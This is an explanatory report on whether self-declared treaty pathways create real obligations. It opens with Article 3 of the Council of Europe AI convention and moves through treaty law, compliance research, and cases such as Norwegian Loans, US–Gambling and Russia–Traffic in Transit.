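# Do Self-Declared Compliance Pathways in International Agreements Produce Real Obligations?

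## How treaties bind states, and how states declare their own terms

Some treaties specify what every member must do. Others set an aim and let each state declare what it will do about it, how it will do it, or which parts of the treaty it will opt out of. A treaty mechanism that lets states do this is a self-declared pathway. A declaration is a state's formal statement, made under such a pathway, of how the treaty will apply to that state or how the state will carry it out.

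The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of European states that works on human rights and democracy, included a self-declared compliance pathway in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Under Article 3, each party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from what private actors, chiefly companies, do with AI systems. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend its declaration at any time. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures and named none. Ukraine's declaration raises the questions of whether it has undertaken anything it could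 fail to do, who could establish such a failure, and whether it would have acted any differently without the treaty.

Those questions come up wherever states write part of their own commitments, and answering them takes some general law first.

### From signature to obligation

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever it is called. Protocols and framework conventions are therefore treaties too. A summit communiqué that governments intended only as a political statement is not a treaty, so the rules below do not apply to it, though it may matter a good deal in politics.

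Most large treaties bind a state in stages. Signature usually comes first and usually does not commit the state to carry out the treaty, though states can agree that signature alone will do so. Ratification is the act by which a state consents, internationally, to be bound. The parliamentary vote that is often also called ratification is a domestic step. After it, the government normally ratifies the treaty internationally by depositing a document with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and its records. Some states call this international step acceptance or approval. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession.

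A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its basic aims. It does not have to start carrying out the treaty.

The treaty itself must also enter into force, on terms its drafters set. The AI convention does so a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, consent to be bound. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and no other ratification. On that record, the convention is not in force, so neither Norway nor Ukraine is yet obliged to do what it declared.

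Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform, so a state is still in breach if its parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute.

Whether a state has performed its treaty obligations depends on what the treaty's words mean. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, also regards this rule as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and binds even those that never joined the Convention. An interpreter therefore cannot let each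 state define open-ended terms such as "address" or "appropriate" as it pleases, although how much content a treaty's aims can give a vague word is often disputed.

### What follows from a breach

A separate body of rules, the law of state responsibility, determines the consequences of breaking a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of these rules. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's members, who are legal experts, to develop and write down international law. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, but courts draw on them heavily as a guide to customary international law.

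A state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation binding on it at the time. The conduct of ministries, legislatures and courts counts as the state's own, but a private company's conduct ordinarily does not, unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

*Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, explains that a state may owe a duty to regulate private actors. If it fails to regulate them, the wrongful act is the state's own omission, so a company's conduct does not have to be attributed to the state. This duty addresses what would otherwise seem a large gap in any treaty about private industry. An advisory opinion is a formal answer to a legal question, in this case from the General Assembly, and it carries authority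 but is not binding as a judgment would be.

A state can breach an obligation without causing damage. For example, a state that misses a mandatory reporting deadline has broken its obligation even if no one is worse off. Damage becomes relevant later, when another state asks for reparation and has to show that the breach caused a loss.

Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that breaches an obligation must still perform it. The state must also stop any continuing wrongful conduct and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. It must make good any injury it caused, whether by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. The available excuses are narrow. A state may plead necessity, for instance, only if breaking the obligation was the sole way to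 protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and if the state did not help bring the situation about.

Which states may object to a breach depends on whom the obligation was owed to. Under a bilateral treaty, the other party may object. Many treaties, including those on climate and human rights, protect an interest that all parties share, so any party may object, even one that the breach has not harmed. An unharmed party can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but it cannot claim reparation for itself.

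An injured state may also take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the state in breach to push that state back into compliance. Countermeasures must be temporary and proportionate to the injury. Before taking them, the injured state must normally call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. It may not use force or set aside the protection of fundamental human rights. The Commission left open whether states that are not injured may take similar steps.

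A state is responsible for a breach from the moment it occurs, even if no court has declared it. But all of this assumes that someone can say what the obligation required, and obligations differ a good deal in how they can be broken.

### Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaches it if the parcel is late, however hard the courier tried. A doctor who takes on a patient has an obligation of conduct, which is to provide competent and attentive treatment. Whether the doctor has met it depends on the treatment, not on whether the patient recovers.

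States take on both duties of result and duties of conduct. A duty to submit a document by a deadline is one of result. A duty to prevent some harm is generally one of conduct, because no government controls everything that happens on its territory. The ICJ said in a 2007 judgment on genocide, which it quoted again in 2025, that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but cannot be obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances.

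In the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice, governments disagreed about which duties under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, were obligations of conduct and which were obligations of result, and about whether some were binding at all. In paragraph 175 of its opinion, the Court called the distinction useful but "not necessarily an impermeable one", since some obligations have features of both. Neither type is automatically more onerous than the other. The two often appear in the same treaty and pursue the same objective by different means. Some provisions do not fit readily into either category, so an interpreter has to take each provision on its own terms.

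An obligation of conduct can demand more of a state than an obligation of result. A state can meet an obligation of result in an afternoon if the duty is only to submit a two-page form every five years. An obligation of conduct, such as a duty to use every available means to keep a dangerous industry safe, may require new legislation, a staffed regulator and years of inspections.

Mixed obligations have also been recognized for some time. In the UN record of an International Law Commission debate, a speaker called Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, one of the two main UN human-rights treaties, "a delicate mix" of obligations of conduct and result. The same speaker thought the distinction useful for explaining the law but doubted that it belonged in a codification. That view seems about right, because the distinction helps identify whether a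 breach lies in the outcome or the effort but does little to define how much the state has to do.

### Due diligence

When a state's obligation is to make an effort, due diligence is the standard for judging whether it has done enough. The ICJ's 2025 opinion describes this standard in unusual detail. A state must set up a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant in making it work. Good intentions are not enough, nor is a law that nobody applies. The rules must cover private operators as well as public ones.

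How much diligence a state owes depends first on the risk. The International Court of Justice considers both the probability and the seriousness of harm, and the standard of conduct becomes more demanding as either rises. Similarly, a surgeon about to open a patient's chest owes more checks than a physician treating a cold. For climate change, where the scientific evidence of grave harm is strong, the judges called the standard "stringent".

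The standard of diligence also changes as new scientific findings or newly available technology make earlier precautions inadequate. A state has to look for the relevant information, within its capacities, rather than wait for it. International standards, including technical norms, count in the assessment even when they are not binding, and can help to show what a diligent state would have done.

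The last main factor is capability. A rich state with a developed administration must do more than a poor one, and any state must do more as its capacity grows. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take a preventive measure. But limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

All this gives due diligence more content than the phrase suggests, but it also makes the standard hard for outsiders to apply. To judge whether a government acted reasonably, they need to know what it knew, what it could afford and what it did, and the government itself holds much of that information.

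### Four kinds of self-declared device

Treaties let states set their own terms in many ways. The four categories below are this report's own and have no legal standing.

A reservation is a statement, made when a state signs or joins a treaty, that excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. Under the Vienna Convention, a statement with this purpose is a reservation "however phrased or named", even if a government calls it a "declaration". Treaties may restrict or forbid reservations. The AI convention permits only one, which allows a federal state to adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states.

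Some treaties let a state choose among options already written into the text. An opt-in clause adds a commitment only if the state accepts it, while an opt-out clause applies the commitment unless the state refuses it. The World Health Organization's health regulations use the opt-out method, binding every member state that does not reject them within a set period. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, when a treaty offers a choice between differing provisions, a state's consent is effective only if the state makes clear which of them it accepts.

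A third group leaves a space in the treaty for the state to fill. Under the Paris Agreement, each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, whereas the earlier Kyoto Protocol set numerical emission limits for a list of states. In an older example from trade law, each member of the World Trade Organization has a schedule listing the maximum tariffs it may charge on particular goods, and the schedule forms part of the treaty. Trading partners bargain over these schedules line by line, while a government draws up its climate plan by itself.

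Finally, many treaties require each state to report on how far it has met its obligations, which may be the same for every state. UN human-rights treaties rely on such reports. Parties to the AI convention must also send one to their joint conference within two years of joining and periodically after that.

A single clause can belong to more than one of these groups. Article 3 of the AI convention looks like an options clause because it offers a choice between two routes. A state that picks "other appropriate measures" still has to decide what those measures are, so it is also filling in content.

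States want treaties that let them declare their own terms because more governments can then join, each can fit the treaty to its own legal system, and no one has to decide in advance which measures will work best. But a state free to write its own terms may promise only what suits it.

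## Four tests of a real obligation

A promise that suits the government making it can still be a real obligation, and an ambitious one can turn out to be empty. Part of the difficulty is that people use "real" in different senses. A lawyer may mean that the promise is legally binding, while a political scientist may mean that it changes what governments do. Four tests keep these senses apart:

- Legal force: does international law bind the state to do anything?
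- Content: is there anything the state could do, or fail to do, that would plainly break the duty?
- Outside judgment: can anyone other than the state decide whether it broke the duty?
- Effect: does the state act differently because of the duty?

A careful reader can usually learn much about legal force, content and outside judgment from the treaty and the state's declaration. Effect is harder to assess, because it depends on what the state would have done without the treaty.

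### What the text of a treaty can settle

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed an influential scheme that uses three measures to compare how law-like international arrangements are. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states, precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply it. Obligation corresponds to legal force, precision to content, and delegation to outside judgment.

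Each measure is a matter of degree, and each can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security, is moderately precise, but its signatories expressly made it non-binding. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and effects out of their definition of legalization. If the definition included compliance, researchers could not test whether legalization leads states to comply.

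Legal force needs to be examined one provision at a time. A document's legal form is either that of a treaty or not, but the legal character of its provisions is a matter of degree. The climate-law scholar Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, defines legal character as the extent to which a provision creates rights and obligations, sets standards for states and lends itself to assessments of compliance. The relevant features include whether the provision says "shall" or "should", how precise its requirements are and how rigorous any oversight is. A document can therefore be a treaty even if some of its articles hardly constrain anyone. One article in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances.

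A rule can pass the content test without being precise. "Do not drive recklessly" is vague, but someone who races past a school at twice the speed limit has plainly broken it. A duty of due diligence can also pass if a government that did nothing would be in breach. A plain breach is harder to identify for the duty to "provide for high labor standards" in the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Abbott and colleagues think many treaty provisions are so general that no one can meaningfully assess compliance with them.

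An outside judge can make up for vague wording. The European Economic Community's founding treaty banned agreements between firms that distorted competition, without listing every kind, and European courts and regulators gradually developed detailed law from the ban. Most treaties have no such institution, so states interpret vague terms for themselves, and no central legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

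Outsiders also need information to judge compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, while Congress insisted on a reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union that prohibited tests of the system's components. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that officials applied those rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and they often depended on design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The treaty was binding and its prohibition had content, yet in practice the United States was judging its own compliance.

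### Compliance and effect in numbers

Suppose two states would each emit 90 units of greenhouse gas a year without a treaty. State A pledges to emit no more than 90 and emits 90. State B pledges to emit no more than 70 and emits 75.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without a treaty | 90 | 90 |
| Pledged limit | 90 | 70 |
| Actual emissions | 90 | 75 |
| Excess over the pledge | 0 | 5 |
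| Effect of the treaty | 0 | 15 |

State A has complied fully, but the treaty has changed nothing. State B has missed its pledge but emits 15 units less than it otherwise would have. Whether the miss is also a breach depends on whether B owed the result or only a proper effort. A ranking by compliance would put A first and give governments that want to rank well a reason to pledge 90.

The top row is the weak point in this calculation because nobody can observe what a state would have emitted without the treaty. Pledges and actual emissions are on record, at least if states report honestly. If B's oldest coal plants were about to close anyway, and its emissions would have fallen to 75 without the treaty, then the treaty's effect is zero. Only the top and last rows of B's column would change.

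### Do states comply because treaties require little?

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply with their treaties. They call this an assumption because they do not believe anyone could measure compliance across all treaties. For example, they ask how one should weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

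They do give reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Officials have too little time to reweigh the pros and cons of every commitment, so they normally follow the rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. Governments also negotiate treaties to fit their interests, often over several years. And most officials accept that a state ought to keep its legal commitments, which helps explain why they word them so carefully.

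On this view, states rarely violate treaties deliberately, and most failures have other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, or the social and economic changes it calls for may take time. Often the state lacks capacity. A government that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes legislation, inspectors, technical knowledge and money. State B's excess of 5 units could easily be a failure of this kind.

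In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) named this approach the managerial school. Its members treat non-compliance as a problem to manage by settling disputes over what a treaty means, offering technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct more visible to the others. They see little use for punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally high, but argued that it was high because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

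They compare the managerial argument to the reasoning of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in one district have cut their rehearsals by 75 percent and make no more mistakes than those in another, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that cut rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. A treaty's equivalent of musical difficulty is its "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the example above, State A's pledge has a depth of 0 and State B's has a depth of 20. B missed its target by 5 units, so its pledge had an effect of 15.

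Downs and colleagues use a simple model to argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The only deterrent is that the cheated country will abandon the treaty for a time. With the values they chose, two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the relationship between depth and enforcement holds wherever states gain by cheating on one another.

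Arms control gives the argument some support. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons fit the argument less well, because they required deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues largely discount these treaties, arguing that the Soviet political system had changed too much for its earlier behaviour to be a fair baseline. That explanation is less convincing for the intermediate-range treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

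Oil pollution from tankers is a more instructive case. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that ships discharged at sea, with little success. They then began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Managerial writers argued that compliance improved because violations were easier to see. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both factors probably mattered, since ports had to notice a violation before they could detain a ship for it.

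High compliance may reflect shallow commitments, and compliance figures alone cannot rule this out. In an ordinary negotiation, other governments may push a state towards a deeper commitment than it wanted. Under a self-declared pathway, each state chooses its own commitment, so high compliance is even weaker evidence that anything has changed.

### Do treaties change states or attract the willing?

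Even a demanding treaty may have little effect if the only states that join would have met its terms anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this selection problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Any difference in health between those who take it and those who don't could come from the drug or from whatever led people to choose it. Medical researchers avoid the problem by assigning patients to groups at random, but nobody can assign states to treaties that way.

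The dispute over how serious the problem is has centred on Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, an opt-in clause under which members undertake not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. A member can choose when to accept the article but cannot formally withdraw, and the IMF gives no direct reward for accepting. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than states that had not, after allowing for differences in their economic circumstances. Simmons attributed this to reputation, arguing that a government loses more credibility with markets for restricting payments if it has legally promised not to.

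Von Stein re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, and found that much of the change came before members accepted the article. About four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. IMF officials usually urged a member to accept the article only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions, so compliance was nearly a condition of acceptance.

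Researchers can control for differences they can measure, such as economic growth. They cannot directly control for others, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, which may lead it both to sign and to lift restrictions. Von Stein's model therefore has one equation for a state's tendency to sign and two for its tendency to restrict payments, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. Each equation includes a term for unmeasured factors, and the model estimates how those affecting signing are correlated with those affecting restrictions. If the correlation were zero, an ordinary comparison would be sound. For signatories it was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led states to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions.

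After this correction, acceptance reduced the likelihood of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens states. Because accepting it takes effort, market participants can infer that a government that accepts already intends to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that does not expect to comply has good reason to stay out, but one that joins may later face temptations it did not foresee, and its legal promise gives it a reason to resist them. They also argued that states may lift restrictions early because they are preparing to sign, which would make the early change an effect of the treaty. Suppose State B had cut its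 emissions from 90 to 75 to prepare to join. An analyst who used its emissions on the day it joined as the baseline would find no effect. Von Stein had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again after states had signed, which a government worried about its reputation would be unlikely to allow.

Simmons and Hopkins also challenged the statistics in their reply. When they ran von Stein's model without the correction for selection, the estimated effect for states that had restricted payments in the previous year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points. They argued that most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a state's last restriction.

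Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with closely matched states that had not signed. The matched states had the same average record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in their economic circumstances, openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. Depending on how they filled gaps in the data, they found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. Signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions in the following year by an estimated 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

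That interval includes both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's original 27. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Still, both sides found that the states that signed already differed from those that did not, and that signing had some effect at first. They disagree about how large the effect was and how long it lasted.

Even on the more sceptical reading, Article VIII is useful, but its usefulness depends on entry being difficult. IMF officials looked at a member's record before encouraging it to accept its obligations under the article. Where any state can easily file whatever declaration it likes, other governments learn little about its intentions from the filing.

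### Why one test cannot stand in for another

Effect is one test of a real obligation, since governments usually make treaties to change something, but it can't be the only one, because a state can change its behaviour without any legal duty to do so. Abbott and colleagues note that even non-binding declarations can shape what states do over time. Whether a commitment is legally binding becomes important when a government changes its mind. The other parties can demand that it resume performance if the commitment was binding, but otherwise they can only criticise or apply political pressure.

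Conversely, a duty that has no effect today may have one later. State A's pledge makes no difference as long as A would emit 90 anyway. But if an economic boom would otherwise raise A's emissions to 110, the pledge gives other states grounds to object.

Clear wording does not guarantee an effect either. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 will not slow them down, but an instruction to "drive slowly" might, if they take it to mean slower than usual. The police would find the speed limit much easier to enforce, so it does better on content and outside judgment but worse on effect.

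A treaty can have an effect without solving the problem it addresses. Chayes and Chayes observe that the parties to the international whaling convention complied fully with their catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Those quotas may still have saved some whales that hunters would otherwise have killed. Similarly, if each state in the emissions example needed to come down to 50, State B's 15 units would be a real effect, but State B would still be 25 units short.

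Evidence of effect also accumulates slowly. The researchers who disagreed about Article VIII had three decades of records. When a treaty is not yet in force or has only just entered into force, an assessment has to rest mainly on its legal force, its content and the arrangements for outside judgment, and any claim about its effect is a forecast.

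## Writing a commitment and judging compliance with it

A treaty can let a state choose what it promises, and can separately let it decide whether it has kept the promise. A tenant who writes "800 euros a month" into a blank lease chooses the rent but must then pay it. If the tenant instead promises to pay "whatever rent I consider I owe", the tenant also judges compliance, and the landlord has little to enforce. Of the four tests, the first lease meets those for content and outside judgment, and the second meets neither. People who dismiss self-declared commitments often assume that a state that chooses its own commitment also judges its own compliance.

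### The argument that a self-judged promise is empty

The classic argument against self-judged promises comes from a dispute over bonds. Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two Norwegian banks issued bonds in France and elsewhere that, according to France, promised repayment in gold. Norway later stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold, and a law of 1923 let debtors postpone payment if a creditor refused notes at face value. After thirty years of diplomatic correspondence, France took the dispute to the ICJ.

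The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. A state can consent by declaring in advance that the Court may hear its disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), France had made such a declaration but had excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction", as the French government itself understood the phrase. These declarations work reciprocally, so Norway could rely on France's exception although it had none of its own. Norway said that it regarded the bonds as a domestic matter, and the judges found by twelve votes to three that they could not hear the case. According to the summary of the judgment, they did not examine whether the French exception was valid, because neither side had questioned it.

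Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, did examine it. He agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but only because he thought France's whole declaration void. His argument has four premises:

1. The exception let the government concerned decide, after a dispute had reached the Court, whether the Court could hear it.
2. Almost any dispute can pass as "essentially" domestic, so the exception could cover nearly everything.
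3. A duty to use the exception in good faith adds nothing, because nobody else may rule on whether the government has done so.
4. A promise is not a legal undertaking if the party making it alone decides whether it exists or how far it extends.

On these premises, France had undertaken no obligation, and its declaration was only a statement of "political principle and purpose". The Court could not strike out the exception and keep the rest, because France would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without it. Lauterpacht also objected that the exception violated the Court's Statute, under which the Court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction. That objection concerns only the Court, whereas the four premises could apply to any treaty.

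Even the first premise's description of the exception was open to dispute. Norway had told the judges that a government must invoke the exception in good faith, and that they could disregard a manifestly abusive claim. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Basdevant seriously doubted that Norway's stated view was enough to end the case. Lauterpacht replied that the governments that used this wording had deliberately denied the Court any power to review them.

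His point about breadth is convincing for the French exception. Governments have called tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners domestic matters, and most of the Court's past judgments concerned what a state had done on its own territory. But the point is weaker for exceptions with a narrower subject. In 1957 the United Kingdom excluded questions that, in its own opinion, affected its national security, and Lauterpacht thought this declaration shared the French defect only "perhaps, to some limited extent". A self-judging clause lets a state decide whether or how far the clause applies to it. If the clause covers only a narrow subject, the rest of the promise remains in force.

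Lauterpacht's claim that good faith means nothing in law without a judge is harder to assess. He had taken the opposite view in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission. He also accepted that most treaties bind states although no court has compulsory power to interpret them, which makes the claim odd. His answer was that under an ordinary treaty neither side has to accept the other's reading, while under the French exception the other side must accept the reading of the state that invokes it. That difference is real, but he conceded that good faith was part of international law and that the governments using the exception did not deny this. The exception removed outside judgment, but whether it removed all legal force is less clear.

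The fourth premise comes from contract law. French law, for instance, treats an obligation as void if it depends purely on the debtor's will. But a party can fix the "extent" of its obligation either when it makes the promise or when somebody asks it to perform. Lauterpacht objected only to the later decision. He accepted that governments may limit what they submit to the Court until little remains, provided that the Court decides whether a dispute falls within it. His general formula, quoted without this qualification, would invalidate every commitment that a state writes for itself.

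### The United States and its gambling entry

Trade law offers an example of a state writing its own commitment while someone else judges compliance with it. In addition to a tariff schedule, each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has a services schedule under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. There it lists the kinds of services it will open to foreign suppliers and, beside each entry, the limits it wants to keep. "None" means no limits, and "Unbound" means no commitment.

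In its 1994 schedule, the United States listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and wrote "None" under limits on market access for services supplied from abroad. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, which had an online gambling industry, complained that American laws shut its companies out of a market that this entry had opened.

The United States replied that it had never promised to admit foreign gambling. It argued that "sporting" in ordinary English can include betting, as in the old phrase "a sporting man", so its exclusion of sporting services covered gambling. Alternatively, it argued that gambling belonged in a residual category, "Other", where it had made no commitment. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) later called the entry an "oversight". It said that American laws against interstate gambling were decades old, and that no government could reasonably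 have thought the United States was making a commitment that conflicted with them.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels that first decide trade disputes, rejected this defence in *United States* (2005). Its report treats a schedule as a common agreement among all members. The appeal judges applied the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation to determine what the members had jointly intended.

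Dictionaries supported both readings of "sporting", and the rest of the treaty did not settle which was meant, so the judges turned to the negotiating documents. The trade secretariat had circulated a list of service sectors for governments to use in drafting their schedules. The list was keyed to a detailed United Nations classification, which puts gambling under "other recreational services", separate from "sporting services". The drafting guidelines called for any government that departed from the list to explain its own categories clearly. The United States had followed the list's structure and wording, and had said in a cover note on several of its drafts that its commitments matched the list unless it indicated otherwise. The judges concluded that the entry included gambling.

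A state that writes "None" may not limit the number of foreign suppliers, and a ban limits it to zero. The WTO's *Findings and Conclusions* list three federal laws that broke the commitment. The United States persuaded the judges that these laws were necessary to protect public morals, but its defence failed because a federal statute on interstate betting on horse races meant it could not show that it applied the ban equally to American companies. Irwin and Weiler (2008) agreed with the judges' reading of the market-access rules but criticised their reasoning for "a textual fetish and a policy phobia".

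The United States had written the entry itself, and the WTO held it to a meaning it said it had never intended. Governments bargain over trade schedules, but this commitment bound the United States even though USTR insisted that nobody had bargained for access to American gambling. The ICJ had already gone further in the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, when it held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by publicly announcing that it would, although no other state had given anything in return.

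USTR responded to the gambling ruling in May 2007 by announcing that it accepted the findings and would use a procedure in the services agreement to remove gambling from the US schedule of commitments. A member that withdraws a commitment this way has to negotiate compensation with the members it affects. In December, USTR (2007) reported deals with the European Union, Canada and Japan, in which the United States committed to keeping certain other markets open, including warehousing and technical testing. These markets were already liberalised, so the promises may have required no change in American policy.

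Antigua did not settle. The WTO authorised it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that Antigua sought this remedy because ordinary trade sanctions would have hurt it far more than the United States. According to the Jamaica Observer (2025), Antigua pursued a settlement instead and had received nothing, while the United States maintained that WTO rules do not provide for monetary payments. *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the United States was still refusing in August 2026. The commitment brought Antigua very little, even though it had legal force and content and an outside body judged compliance with it.

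### An appeal court without judges

Antigua would probably get less far today. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal and has lacked them since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. Panels still hear cases, but a panel's report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot do so while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. In the gambling case, the United States lost before a panel in November 2004 and then appealed. The same appeal now would leave the panel's findings without binding force.

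The deadlock over Appellate Body vacancies continues. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), an account of a meeting on 24 November, reports that 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the vacancies be filled, and that the United States again refused. The United States argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some members, not including the United States, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final.

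This leaves the gambling ruling intact as a statement of law. A state's own schedule still binds it, and a panel can still publish a reasoned finding that the state has breached it. But after seeing the finding, the losing state can now choose whether to let it become binding. Lauterpacht objected to much the same choice, though in his case the state made it before the judges had considered the merits.

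### Security clauses and "which it considers necessary"

Security exceptions, by contrast, use the same text for all parties, but that text seems to let each state judge for itself when the exception applies.

The ICJ considered such a clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked France for the file of its investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 treaty obliged the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but either could refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused the request because the file contained intelligence material.

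The Court agreed that the clause gave France very wide discretion but held that France had to use it in good faith. It checked whether France's reasons for refusing fell within the grounds in the treaty and whether the right authority had made the decision, and it found for France on both points. However, it found that France had breached a separate duty to tell Djibouti why it had refused, and it treated that finding as a sufficient remedy.

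The wording resembles the exception in *Norwegian Loans*, but France had agreed to let the Court hear Djibouti's case, so the clause could excuse a refusal to help without also removing the Court's jurisdiction. A state can therefore keep wide discretion over its obligations and still face judicial review.

The main treaty on trade in goods contains the best-known clause of this type. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a member's use of the clause.

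In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel decided how far it could review a state's use of the security exception. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception and argued that this ended the panel's review. The panel disagreed and considered each part of the clause separately. The panel could determine, as a question of fact, whether there was a war or other emergency. Russia could largely define its own security interests, but had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to bear at least a plausible relation to those interests. Russia alone could decide whether the measures were necessary. The panel found that relations between the two countries since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency, and it ruled in Russia's favor.

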